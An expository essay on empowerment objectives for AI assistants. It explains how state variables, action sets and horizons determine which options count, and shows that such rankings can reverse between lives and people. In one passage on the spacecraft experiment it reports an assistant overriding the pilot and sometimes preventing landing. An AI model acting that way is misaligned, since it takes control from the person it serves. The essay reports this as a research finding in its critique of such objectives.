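# How state and action representations decide what empowerment objectives count as options

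## How empowerment objectives score a person's situation

Empowerment measures how much an agent (an animal, a robot or a person) can influence what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and is measured in bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general motive for artificial creatures. A creature with no more pressing task should move to wherever it could bring about the largest number of different outcomes. Later researchers proposed AI assistants that increase the number of different futures a person can bring about and let the person choose among them, instead of trying to work out what the person wants.

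An assistant can only raise an empowerment score that it can compute, and it computes the score from someone's description of the world. That description has a few standard parts.

### A person in a small room

A person stands in a three-by-three room of nine squares. The state is the person's situation at a given moment, here the square they occupy. The action set contains five moves, which are going one square north, south, east or west, or staying put. A move into a wall leaves the person where they were. The horizon is the number of moves ahead that the score covers, and the reachable set is every state the person could bring about within that horizon. With a horizon of one move, the reachable set has five squares from the middle of the room and three from a corner. With a horizon of two, it has nine and six.

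The state representation is the list of variables the model uses to distinguish situations, along with the values each variable can take. The representation of the room above has one variable, position, with nine values. It doesn't record which way the person faces, whether the light is on, or who else is there, so situations that differ only in those respects count as the same state. A coarser representation might record only the column, and the person in the middle could then reach three states within one step instead of five.

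### From messages to reachable states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an action as a message that the agent sends through the world, which may transmit it well or badly, and the later state as the message received. Their measure is how much one can learn about the action from the later state.

Information theory expresses this through entropy, written H, which is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of it and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one thing drops when somebody learns another. For an action A and a later state S′:

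I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The mutual information between an action and a later state is the uncertainty about that state before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains once it is known. If a person flips a working light switch or leaves it alone with equal odds, the mutual information between the action and the lamp's later state is one bit. If the switch is dead, it is zero.

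Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal, so a person who never touches the switch sends nothing along a perfectly good wire. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(A; S′), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to the state the agent is in afterwards, given the current state s:

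E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum taken over all distributions on sequences of n actions

Most of the early work assumes that the agent chooses its whole action sequence in advance, without observing the results along the way. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first eight years, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the maximising distribution serves only to compute the score, and the agent doesn't have to act on it. Salge and Polani (2017) point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that an agent seeking empowerment may well prefer a spot from which it could jump off a cliff, because it wants to have that option, but it won't jump if the fall would break it.

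In a deterministic world the formula collapses into a count. Each action sequence leads to exactly one end state, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty remains: H(S′ | A) is zero, and the mutual information is simply H(S′). Entropy over a set of states is greatest when all of them are equally likely. The agent could produce that even spread by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal odds. With N reachable states the entropy is then log₂ N, and so:

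E(s) = log₂ N

The middle of the small room scores log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, at a horizon of one step, and the corner scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Extra actions that lead to the same place add nothing to the score. In Klyubin and colleagues' example, an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. Because the score is logarithmic, losing half of its reachable states lowers an agent's score by one bit, whether it started with four or four million.

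Noise lowers the score. Suppose a lift serves two floors, and each button takes the rider to the floor on its label nine times in ten and to the other floor otherwise. The rider can still reach both floors, but their empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because the button pressed no longer reliably determines where the lift stops.

### The maze

The example that introduced the measure is a ten-by-ten maze with walls between some of the squares. The agent has the same five actions as the person in the small room. With a horizon of five steps, there are 3,125 action sequences, many of which end in the same square. The score is the logarithm of the number of different squares where they end. Klyubin and colleagues computed it for every square, and the scores ranged from 3.46 bits to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable squares. On an endless open grid, an agent can reach 61 squares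 in five steps, for a score of 5.93 bits. Even from the best square in the maze, the agent can reach about a quarter fewer squares than on the open grid, and from the worst it can reach over four-fifths fewer.

High scores fall in well-connected squares. With a ten-step horizon, squares with higher empowerment tended to have a shorter average walk to every other square in the maze, so a local calculation gave some information about the whole maze. Salge and colleagues note that nobody has characterised the worlds in which this holds, and that something just outside the horizon could change the result completely.

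The calculation ignores what is in the squares. If the end of a blind alley held the one thing the agent cared about, the alley would still score 3.46 bits. According to the survey, an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state unless that state is highly empowered.

### Measures that bring in behaviour or goals

Channel capacity is a maximum over all the ways a person could choose their actions. A second measure, effective empowerment, uses the person's actual behaviour instead. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as the mutual information between the person's actions over the horizon and the state at the end of it, with everyone else also behaving as they actually do. In a two-floor lift whose buttons work perfectly, a rider who goes to each floor half the time has an effective empowerment of one bit, while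 a rider who always goes home to the upper floor has zero.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave. This is true of the maximum over the behaviours available to the agent, but it doesn't follow from their formula, which uses the behaviour the agent actually follows. A key the agent never uses adds nothing under that formula, so it doesn't count a person's ability to leave if they always stay.

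Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, deliberately chose the behaviour-based version. They measure the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, then sum these amounts over time, discounting later ones. They aim to help people reach the states they are likely to want, rather than all states, and use the person's current habits as a guide to which states those are.

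The third measure, goal-based power, starts from goals. A goal here is a set of states, those in which the person would have got what they were after. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, score a situation as

W = log₂ Σ P(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal g on a list, P(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than one. A person who can secure any one of k goals for certain scores log₂ k, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, each outcome is attainable with probability one half. At ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the score is zero.

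With ζ = 1, the coin tosses would also have scored one bit, so the preference for reliability comes from the exponent. The unreliable lift, with each floor as a goal, scores about 0.70 bits at ζ = 2. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the same formula from axioms, argues that 2 is the natural value for the exponent, and discounts goals that take longer to reach.

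The two approaches are mathematically close. Goal-based power is at least as large as empowerment when every end state is its own goal, ζ is 1, and the person never makes a mistake. In the lift example, goal-based power is 0.85 and empowerment is 0.53. If the model allows for human error, goal-based power can be smaller than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's main objections to channel capacity are that it doesn't account for people misjudging things and that it has no clear interpretation as a person's ability to get what they want.

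All three measures need a list of states, a list of actions and a model of how actions lead from one state to another. The only other thing empowerment needs is a horizon. Effective empowerment also needs the person's behaviour, which a designer can get by observation. The method of Myers and colleagues learns its representation of states from recorded experience, so nobody has to write the dynamics down, but the assistant must be able to see the person's actions. Goal-based power needs the most input, because the designer has to supply a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, including their habits and errors. Heitzig and Potham call for outsiders to attack their proposal, and they list the granularity of the world model and the choice of potential goals among its possible points of failure, because a convenient but inaccurate model would produce wishful thinking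 about how much power people have.

### From creatures to assistants

The idea of empowerment began with a question about evolution. Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback, mostly in the form of death, so a more immediate signal of how well it is placed would help. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005 by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, lists candidates for such a signal: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status, and the money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to its owner, but the paper argues that more of any of them means more options. Sugar gives the bacterium time to move elsewhere, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money opens up more activities. The paper also draws on the board game Othello, whose players had found it advantageous to keep many moves available.

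The principle behind empowerment has been summarized as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", a rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what else to do.

Salge and Polani extended empowerment from an agent's own options to someone else's. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human. Such rules require the robot to understand "harm", and lawyers still argue over what that word covers. Salge and Polani proposed that the robot instead compute the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's later perceptions, and act to keep it high. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam without damage. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and falls when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. Blocking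 the beam raises the person's empowerment only if they are close enough to cross it within the horizon. Empowerment was still secondary to the robot's assigned job.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, ran what they believed was the first test of such an assistant with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant's reward was an ordinary task reward plus a weighted empowerment term. Computing true empowerment was too slow for live use, so they instead used the variance of the end states that random actions produced. Users still landed successfully more often.

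In later work, empowerment is the whole objective rather than a tie-breaker. Myers and colleagues train their assistant on empowerment alone. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the objective to coding assistants built on language models. The assistant writes the longest continuation of a program that is predictable enough by a language model's estimate, then stops, so that the programmer doesn't have to write boilerplate but still makes the design decisions. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an assistant with no beliefs about people's actual goals could be both safe and useful.

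### The case against guessing goals

The usual alternative to empowerment is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and help them achieve it. Advocates of empowerment think this goes wrong too easily. People act against their own aims, change their minds, or don't yet know what they want. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour, so an assistant can't tell which one the person has, however long it observes them. An assistant that optimises for the wrong goal can leave the person worse off than having no assistant.

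Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment in a small grid. A simulated person walks greedily towards a goal square, heavy blocks stand in the way, and the assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. In the harder version, four blocks enclose the person in the centre. When the assistant that inferred goals had a list of only two candidates, including the true goal, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, after 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50 per cent when the list contained every square on the grid, and to 55 per cent when a short list left out the true goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average. An assistant told the goal in advance took 1.91.

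In each failure, the assistant was unsure or mistaken about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the assistant nothing further to learn from. The assistant had no way to ask about the goal, which is a good part of why it couldn't recover from one wrong guess. The experiment also shows that empowerment performs worse than inference when a good guess is available, and Du and colleagues say that inference is the better method when the set of goals is small and correct.

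Myers and colleagues report a similar comparison in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with simulated people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, while one that inferred rewards scored 39 and one that acted at random scored 69. They also prove that, over a sufficiently long horizon, raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on a person's average reward. The proof makes the strong assumption that people's wants are spread evenly over all the states in the model. Dividing the world into different states would change which wants are typical, so the guarantee depends on how the states are defined.

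Another argument for empowerment objectives has less to do with error. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects so the person can walk. An assistant that knows the goal has no particular reason to prefer moving the objects, but one that maximises the person's own ability to act does. That preference appeals to people who worry that capable machines will leave humans passive.

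### Which differences count

Du and colleagues open with a picture of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal may open door B. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C and so adds no new option.

That last judgement depends on what the state records. D is redundant if only the final location matters, but it might be a separate option if the state also included what a person passes on the way. The companion paper of 2005 raised the same difficulty with the example of turning a book's page with the left hand or the right, which leaves the same page visible but feels different to the reader. It concluded that the agent's own perception decides whether the results differ, regardless of how much control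 the agent appears to have from outside. This settles the question for a creature that computes its own score. But an assistant computes somebody else's score from a model that a designer wrote or trained, so any difference the person perceives but the model leaves out does not affect the score.

Myers and colleagues give an example of how this could do harm. A family that has a child has far fewer options for where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way of people having children. The same worry applies to a man who looks after his mother, or a woman who won't leave the valley she grew up in. Their scores may be low because the model counts destinations and has no variable for anything that a shared life or a familiar place makes possible. Or their scores may be low however the model describes their situations, because they have given up options that others keep.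 It remains unclear who decides which differences the model counts, and how much of the low score would remain if that choice were better.

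## How the choice of state variables decides what counts as an option

The 2005 paper that introduced the maze also has a box experiment that shows how the score changes when the state includes one more variable. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid with the usual five actions and a horizon of five steps. The state is the reading from a sensor that reports the agent's position. On the empty grid, the agent can reach 61 squares from any position, so it always scores 5.93 bits. The experimenters then added a single box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the sensor also reported the box's position.

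A box that the agent can't push lowers the scores of the squares around it, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. From right beside the box, the agent can reach 58 squares instead of 61. It loses the square under the box and the two farthest squares in the line behind it, which are too far to reach by walking around the box. The scores are the same whether or not the agent perceives the box, because the box never moves and a sensor for its position would give the same reading whatever the agent did. The box still blocks an agent that can't perceive it, and so limits the positions that agent can reach.

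A pushable box slides along when the agent walks into it, so it blocks nothing. If the agent doesn't perceive the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as in an empty grid. If the agent does perceive it, empowerment is still 5.93 bits far from the box but rises to 7.79 bits close by, or about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and the box. Two routes to the same square now count separately if they leave the box in different places. Perceiving the box lets the agent distinguish more of the states its actions can produce, but as Salge and colleagues point out, it doesn't increase the number of those states.

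A feature of the world adds to the empowerment score only if the state records it and the agent's actions can change it. A box's position adds nothing if the box is fixed, because no action changes it, or if the box is unseen, because the state leaves its position out.

The choice of variables also changes which places score best. An agent should move towards a pushable box if it perceives the box; otherwise it has no reason to prefer one square to another. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. But if a model of a person records little besides location, an assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will work on where the person can go, even though nobody decided that location mattered most.

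### The agent's sensors and the assistant's model

In the box experiment, the sensor belonged to the agent whose empowerment the experimenters were computing. The 2005 companion paper defends this choice with the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, directly or indirectly, the paper doesn't count the neuron as under the patient's control.

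This made sense because the measure was meant to guide the creature's own behaviour, and a creature can't act on information it doesn't have. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, require that an agent can evaluate its motivation from its own sensor readings and model of the world. They also want the measure to carry over when the body changes, just as a person who goes blind should keep the same underlying drives and adapt them to the new situation.

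Some assistants have to estimate what the person will perceive, as the robot does in Salge and Polani's proposal. Other designs leave the person's perceptions out. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues counted the distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. In the spacecraft experiment, the state included the craft's velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and contact with the ground, but the empowerment term used only the spread of its final positions. A pilot can tell a level craft from a tilting one, but tilt affected the empowerment term only by changing where the craft ended up.

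That choice worked well enough for the task, since a craft has to be under control before it can reach many positions. But when Du and colleagues gave the empowerment term too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, and sometimes prevented landing. They attributed this to prioritizing stability too heavily. The choice of variable probably made the problem worse, because a craft on the ground can reach few positions and the empowerment term does not reward it for having landed.

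Heitzig and Potham take the states from the assistant's own world model. They hope to derive the possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so the assistant wouldn't need data on individuals. This protects people from an assistant that has misjudged them personally. It also means a distinction somebody cares about gets into the model only if enough other people care about it too, or if the designer happens to include it.

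The assistant's model can also record too much. Suppose a blind man's assistant has a camera, and its model records whether his lamp is on. In that model, the light switch is worth one bit. Under the agent-centred definition it is worth nothing, unless he feels the heat of the bulb or somebody mentions the light. Yet he may well want the lamp on for visitors. People want many things they will never perceive, such as a good life for their grandchildren after their death. Counting only perceived differences suits a creature choosing its next move, but it is much less convincing as an account of what a person can do.

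Neither the person's senses nor the assistant's model is clearly the right source of distinctions. The person cares about some results that they do not perceive, and the assistant's model contains whatever distinctions its designer or its training put there.

### Staying or leaving

Suppose a man's mother needs care. He can stay in the village and look after her, which the model treats as ruling out a move, or he can take a job that lets him live in any of ten towns. Each town includes the villages around it, and his own village belongs to one of the ten. He also has eight ties in the village, with friends, neighbours and a choir. If he stays, he can keep up each tie or let it lapse. The job leaves him time for only one, so the other seven will lapse.

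The horizon is a year, and the world is deterministic. Each score below is for his situation after he makes the choice. Whether caring really removes the moves is a question about the action set, which stays fixed here so that only the state representation varies.

| What the state records | If he stays as a carer | If he takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 state, 0 bits | 10 states, 3.32 bits |
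| Town, and whether he keeps up each tie | 256 states, 8 bits | 20 states, 4.32 bits |
| Settlement (10,000 in all), and whether he keeps up each tie | 256 states, 8 bits | 20,000 states, 14.29 bits |
| Settlement, and each tie graded in five steps | 390,625 states, 18.58 bits | 50,000 states, 15.61 bits |

Both lives stay the same from row to row. If the model records only the town, staying looks like a complete loss of options. If it also includes the ties, the carer can produce 2⁸ combinations of kept and lapsed ties by staying, and staying comes out well ahead. Dividing the ten towns into a total of 10,000 settlements puts the job ahead again. This adds 9.97 bits to the job and nothing to staying, since the carer can't leave the one settlement he is in. Grading each tie from lapsed to close adds 1.32 bits for every tie he can vary, which comes to 10.58 bits if he stays and 1.32 if he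 takes the job.

With M places on the map and L grades for each tie, he can reach L⁸ states by staying and M × L by taking the job, so staying scores higher when L⁷ is greater than M. If the model records only whether a tie exists, the two choices score the same when there are 128 places. With 10,000 places, taking the job scores higher if ties have three grades, but staying scores higher if they have four. It's hard to imagine anyone justifying a fourth grade of friendship on the ground that it determines whether he is better off at home.

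The example assumes that the carer can keep up any combination of the eight ties, which raises his score. If caring left him time for at most three, he could reach 93 combinations, and his score in the second row would fall from 8 bits to 6.54. If all eight people belonged to one circle that he had to keep or lose as a whole, the ties would add only one bit, and the job would score higher even with only ten towns on the map. The measure counts the combinations he can bring about, so eight relationships add eight bits only if he can vary each one separately.

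His tie to his mother isn't one of the eight. He can't let it lapse while he is her carer, so recording it would add nothing to his score, like recording the position of a box that never moves.

### Why refinement can't lower a score

In every row of the table, a more detailed state left each score the same or raised it. This holds in noisy worlds too, and it follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory. Processing a received message can't add information about what the sender sent, and merging states is a kind of processing. Anyone who knows the settlement where the man lives can work out the town, so the town can't carry more information about his actions than the settlement does.

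Write S′ for the later state in the detailed model and f(S′) for the coarser state that contains it. The information in the detailed state splits into two parts:

I(A; S′) = I(A; f(S′)) + I(A; S′ | f(S′))

The last term is the information about the actions that the detailed state adds once the coarse state is known. It is never negative, so for any way of choosing actions, the detailed state gives at least as much information about them as the coarse state does.

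Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so the proof requires one more step. The distribution of actions that gives the most information in the coarse model gives at least as much in the detailed model, whose own best distribution may give more. Empowerment in the detailed model is therefore at least as high. The step is unnecessary for effective empowerment, because the person's behaviour is the same in both models.

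The inequality needs more care in some other settings. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They show that the plain inequality can't be applied to the chain from goals to actions to outcomes when people adjust their actions along the way, because the actions then depend on earlier states as well as on the goal. Merging states avoids this problem because the coarse state depends only on the detailed one, however the person came to act.

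The result also assumes that the two models differ only in how they describe the later state. A finer description of the starting state can lower an individual's score. Suppose a door is locked half the time, a man inside can push it or leave it alone, and the model records only whether he ends up inside or outside. If the starting state leaves out whether the door is locked, he scores 0.32 bits. If it includes the lock, he scores one bit when the door is unlocked and zero when it is locked. The average rises to half a bit, in line with a general result that Salge and colleagues report, but the man behind the locked door loses the 0.32 bits he had only because the model left out the lock.

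Adding variables to describe what people can bring about therefore can't lower anybody's score. But it can raise one score by ten bits and leave another unchanged, as the finer map did for the two lives. The inequality compares one life with itself under two models, so it doesn't limit how the gap between two lives can change. Adding detail until the ranking settles doesn't solve this either, because a state that records everything the person has done creates other problems.

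For an assistant, part of a rise in the score may also come from a change in the model. A creature that evolves a better sensor for the effects of its own actions gains empowerment, and the companion paper of 2005 treats this as a legitimate way to gain it, along with moving to a better place. But if an assistant's designer divides the map more finely, the man with the job gains ten bits without being able to do anything new. Scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same representation.

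### Which rankings depend on the representation

In a deterministic world, we can work out by counting which comparisons a designer could reverse by merging states. Let X and Y be the sets of states that a person could reach in each of two lives, using the most detailed description available. A coarsening sorts all the states into groups and treats each group as one state. The score of a life is then the logarithm of the number of groups that contain at least one state the person could reach in it.

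If neither set contains the other and each has at least two states, then X includes some state x that isn't in Y. One coarsening puts x in a group by itself and every other state in a second group. All of Y falls into the second group, so Y scores log₂ 1, or zero bits. X includes x and at least one other state, so it has states in both groups and ranks higher, with a score of one bit. The same argument with a state that is in Y but not in X gives a coarsening that ranks Y higher.

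The condition about two states matters because a life with only one reachable state scores zero under every coarsening, so its score can equal another life's but never exceed it.

Now suppose that Y contains X. Then Y touches every group that X touches, however the designer draws the groups, so a coarsening can make their scores equal but can't give X the higher one. This half of the result extends to worlds with noise. If a person in one life can produce the effect of every action open to them in the other, with the same probabilities, they can send every message they could have sent in the other life, and merging states can't give that other life a higher score.

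In the village example, each choice lets the man reach states that the other does not. In the model with ten towns and eight ties, he can reach 256 states by staying and 20 by taking the job. Two states are in both sets. In these, he lives in his home town, the seven ties have lapsed, and he has either kept or lost the eighth. He can therefore reach 254 states only by staying and 18 only by taking the job. A model that records only whether he has kept up all eight ties gives one bit of empowerment to staying and none to the job. A model that records only whether he lives in the capital, one of the nine other towns, does the opposite.

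Recording only towns, however, merges 256 different outcomes into one. The carer can be in one town, and the man with the job can be in that town or nine others. Staying therefore appears to offer a strict subset of what the job offers, but only because of this merging. If the lives themselves were related this way, the low score for staying would be beyond dispute, because no choice of groups could reverse it.

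A designer can therefore use a coarse model to rule out containment, but not to confirm it. If each life has outcomes the other lacks in a coarse model, neither can contain the other in any finer model, because states in different groups are different states. Containment in a coarse model proves very little, since a group may include outcomes that only the seemingly contained life has. Low scores that rest on containment in a model of locations therefore most need rechecking.

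Ten towns, 10,000 settlements, a yes or no for each friendship and a five-step scale are all choices in the table that a sensible modeller might make, and they give conflicting rankings. A defender of empowerment could fairly object that models with only two groups are absurd and that nobody would build one. The argument from those models shows only that such coarsenings exist, but the conflict in the table doesn't depend on them.

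Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a similar reversal from an assistant's point of view. A robot can offer a person one of two interfaces. One has seven switches that respond to the person, but every route to the person's four possible goals is blocked. The other opens the routes but freezes the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the possible sequences of states over three steps, including intermediate states. The switches allow 512 sequences, or 9 bits, while the open routes allow 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore offer the switches, even though the person could reach any of the four goals with certainty if the routes were open.

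Counting only final states would lower the scores to 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 bits for the open routes, so the switches would still rank higher. Merging all the switch settings into one state would reverse the order, because the switches would then score zero and the routes would keep their score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch of scale, in that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. People care whether a room is clean, they write, not where each dust particle is. That is a good reason to merge the positions of dust particles, but it relies on information about what people care about, which the empowerment formula doesn't contain.

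The axioms behind goal-based power also leave the question open. Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms about what should happen when the world model is refined, which would have helped determine how to measure a person's ability to attain a goal. They chose the simplest workable formula instead because the extra axioms would have needed complicated notation.

Some rankings do not depend on the choice of state variables. If a man in a locked room receives a key and can still do everything he could do before, he has at least as many options under every coarsening of the state. An assistant that made only changes of this kind would not reduce a person's options, whichever coarsening was used. But most serious choices in life remove some options and add others, and how they rank depends on the representation.

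### Comparing two different people

The two lives compared so far are both possible lives of one man. His ties, his village and his mother are the same in both, so it makes sense to ask whether a given state is open to him in one life, the other, or both. An assistant that serves several people, or has to choose whom to help, needs to compare different people's scores, which raises a further difficulty.

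Suppose one woman cares for her father in a village, and another, who has never met her, has a job that lets her live in any of ten towns. Each woman can reach only states of her own life, so the other woman can't reach a state in which the carer has kept up her friendship with a neighbour. Taken literally, the two reachable sets have nothing in common, so neither contains the other. As long as each woman can reach at least two states, for either woman there is a coarsening (a way of treating different states as the same) that ranks her first.

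Making the comparison less arbitrary requires deciding which states of one life correspond to which states of the other, such as whether one woman's friendship is equivalent to the other's, or whether a move between two towns is the same option for both. Some correspondences are easy to accept. Hardly anyone would deny that a prisoner has fewer options than a free person with the same abilities and relationships. It is much harder to say what in the second woman's life corresponds to being the person everyone in a village comes to for advice.

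Returning to each person's own perceptions doesn't solve this. Suppose two neighbours have identical gardens, but one can tell forty kinds of birdsong apart while the other hears only birds. If the score uses their own distinctions, and what they plant affects which birds come, the birdwatcher can have more empowerment than the neighbour. A shared model would score them equally, but only by ignoring a difference that one of them perceives or crediting the other with a difference she doesn't perceive. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as universal, in the sense that one can compute it for very different creatures and get comparable values. The values are all in bits, but a bit is one doubling of the number of distinguishable states, and those states can be completely different things.

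In Yang and colleagues' experiments on assistants that help one person at another's expense, a user and a bystander share a small grid, and a single state covers both of them and the boxes around them. The two people move through the same squares towards goals of the same kind, which makes their empowerment unusually easy to compare. When the assistant maximised the equally weighted sum of their empowerment scores, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had lowered it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward. Yang and colleagues note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", and that the method assumes the assistant knows what actions each bystander can take. In a village, the assistant would also need to know how to weigh states of one person's life against states of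 another's.

The size of this problem depends on how an objective combines people's scores. A plain sum is fairly forgiving. If a finer map adds the same number of bits to a person's score whatever the assistant does, the addition has no effect on which action comes out best. Heitzig and Potham's objective is more sensitive, because it deliberately gives more weight to people with less power. It combines the scores W of all the people affected as

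P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective favours the least powerful. One of the axioms behind this formula is anonymity, which requires that P depend only on which scores occur and not on who has them. That is an attractive principle of fairness, and it takes for granted that a given score means the same thing for everyone.

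The village example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that the carer and the woman with the job have the same reachable states as the man had in his two lives, that each state is a goal the person could attain for certain, and that there is no discount for delay. Suppose also that ξ is 1, a value that Heitzig and Potham suggest in their 2025 paper. The objective then weights a small increase in a person's score in inverse proportion to the number of states she can reach. If the model records only towns, a small gain for the carer counts ten times as much as an equal gain for the other woman. If the model also includes the eight ties, a gain for the woman with the job counts about thirteen times as much as one for the carer. Dividing the map into settlements then makes the carer's gain count 78 times as much as the other woman's, and grading the ties after that makes the other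 woman's gain count nearly eight times as much as the carer's.

Heitzig and Potham take a step towards making scores comparable by building them from probabilities, since an 80 per cent chance of attaining a goal means the same for anybody. This avoids a familiar problem with adding up people's satisfaction, where one person with extreme feelings outweighs everybody else. But it makes people comparable only one goal at a time. The score also depends on how many goals each person's list contains. If the designer lists a thousand places to live and a single entry for friendship, the carer will look powerless even though each probability on her list is correct.

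## How the choice of actions and time steps changes the score

A model's state variables determine which outcomes count as different. Its list of actions and the time each action takes determine which of those outcomes a person can bring about. They also put an upper limit on every score, which adding detail to the state cannot raise.

### The ceiling

Suppose a person has k actions at each step. Over n steps they can choose among kⁿ sequences of actions. The later state can't reveal more about the chosen sequence than there was to find out, which is the entropy of the sequence, and that entropy is greatest when all the sequences are equally likely. So:

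I(A; S′) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ kⁿ = n log₂ k

With five actions, the maximum score is 2.32 bits for one step and 11.61 bits for five. The score reaches this maximum only when every sequence of actions has a distinguishable result. Even on an open grid, a five-step agent scores only 5.93 bits, because most of its sequences end in a square that other sequences also reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the same maximum for a person who observes the results and adjusts along the way.

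The highest score in the village example, 18.58 bits, requires at least 390,625 different courses of action within the year. A choice among three actions each month would allow enough. A model that gives the man only one choice a year, to stay or leave, limits his score to one bit, no matter how many levels of friendship it distinguishes.

### Movements, errands and life decisions

In this example, one of two sisters keeps the family orchard in the valley where they grew up, and the other rents a flat in a city. Only the actions and the horizon change. The state always records each sister's position in her room, where she spent the day, who helped her, where she lives and who runs the orchard.

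| Actions in the model | Horizon | Sister in the valley | Sister in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bodily movements | Two moves | 9 states, 3.17 bits | 9 states, 3.17 bits |
| One errand a day | One day | 4 states, 2 bits | 32 states, 5 bits |
| One errand a day, or asking somebody for a day's help | One day | 64 states, 6 bits | 36 states, 5.17 bits |
| One life decision a year | One year | 2 states, 1 bit | 8 states, 3 bits |

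Each sister stands in the middle of a three-by-three room. The valley sister has four places worth a trip and 60 households that would help if asked, while the city sister has 32 places and four friends. Each year, the valley sister can keep the orchard or rent it to a tenant, and the city sister can stay or move to one of seven other cities. The designer didn't include moving away among the valley sister's options because she would never choose it.

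When the actions are bodily movements and the horizon is short, a prisoner gets the same score as anyone else in a room of that shape. Over a long enough horizon, the movements would add up to errands, but a day of one-second moves has 86,400 steps and a maximum score of about 200,000 bits, and no computer could enumerate every possible sequence. A designer who wants to compare whole lives therefore has to choose a set of larger actions.

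An agent's available actions can determine whether another person affects its score. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) computed three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with a passenger waiting at one of four marked squares. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up and drop off. Squares in the middle generally score high and corners score low, but a waiting passenger raises the scores of the passenger's square and those up to two steps away. Without the pick-up action, the taxi could not move the passenger, so the passenger would add nothing to the score.

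The choice of actions also determines whether a relationship affects the score. Suppose a woman needs a car for the day, and the state records whether she gets one. A neighbour who trusts her lends it nine times in ten, and one who doesn't lends it one time in ten. If the action set includes asking, she scores 0.76 bits with the trusting neighbour and 0.05 bits with the other. If it contains only movements around her own house, she scores zero with both. Adding the neighbour's trust to the state wouldn't raise the zero scores, because none of her movements changes that trust.

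Movement affects friendships a little, since people can visit or stay away. This adds at most about one bit per friend to the score, for the choice between keeping up the friendship and letting it lapse, and leaves out most of what people do with each other. For example, an apology can restore a friendship that visits alone would not, and a promise changes what someone else does next.

### Several actions with one result

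Adding an action with the same result as an existing one raises the upper limit on empowerment but not empowerment itself, because the agent can reach the maximum without using the duplicate. Substitute measures that assume the agent acts at random can change when a duplicate is added. Jung and colleagues give an agent a hundred actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Its empowerment is one bit, but if it picks its actions at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same.

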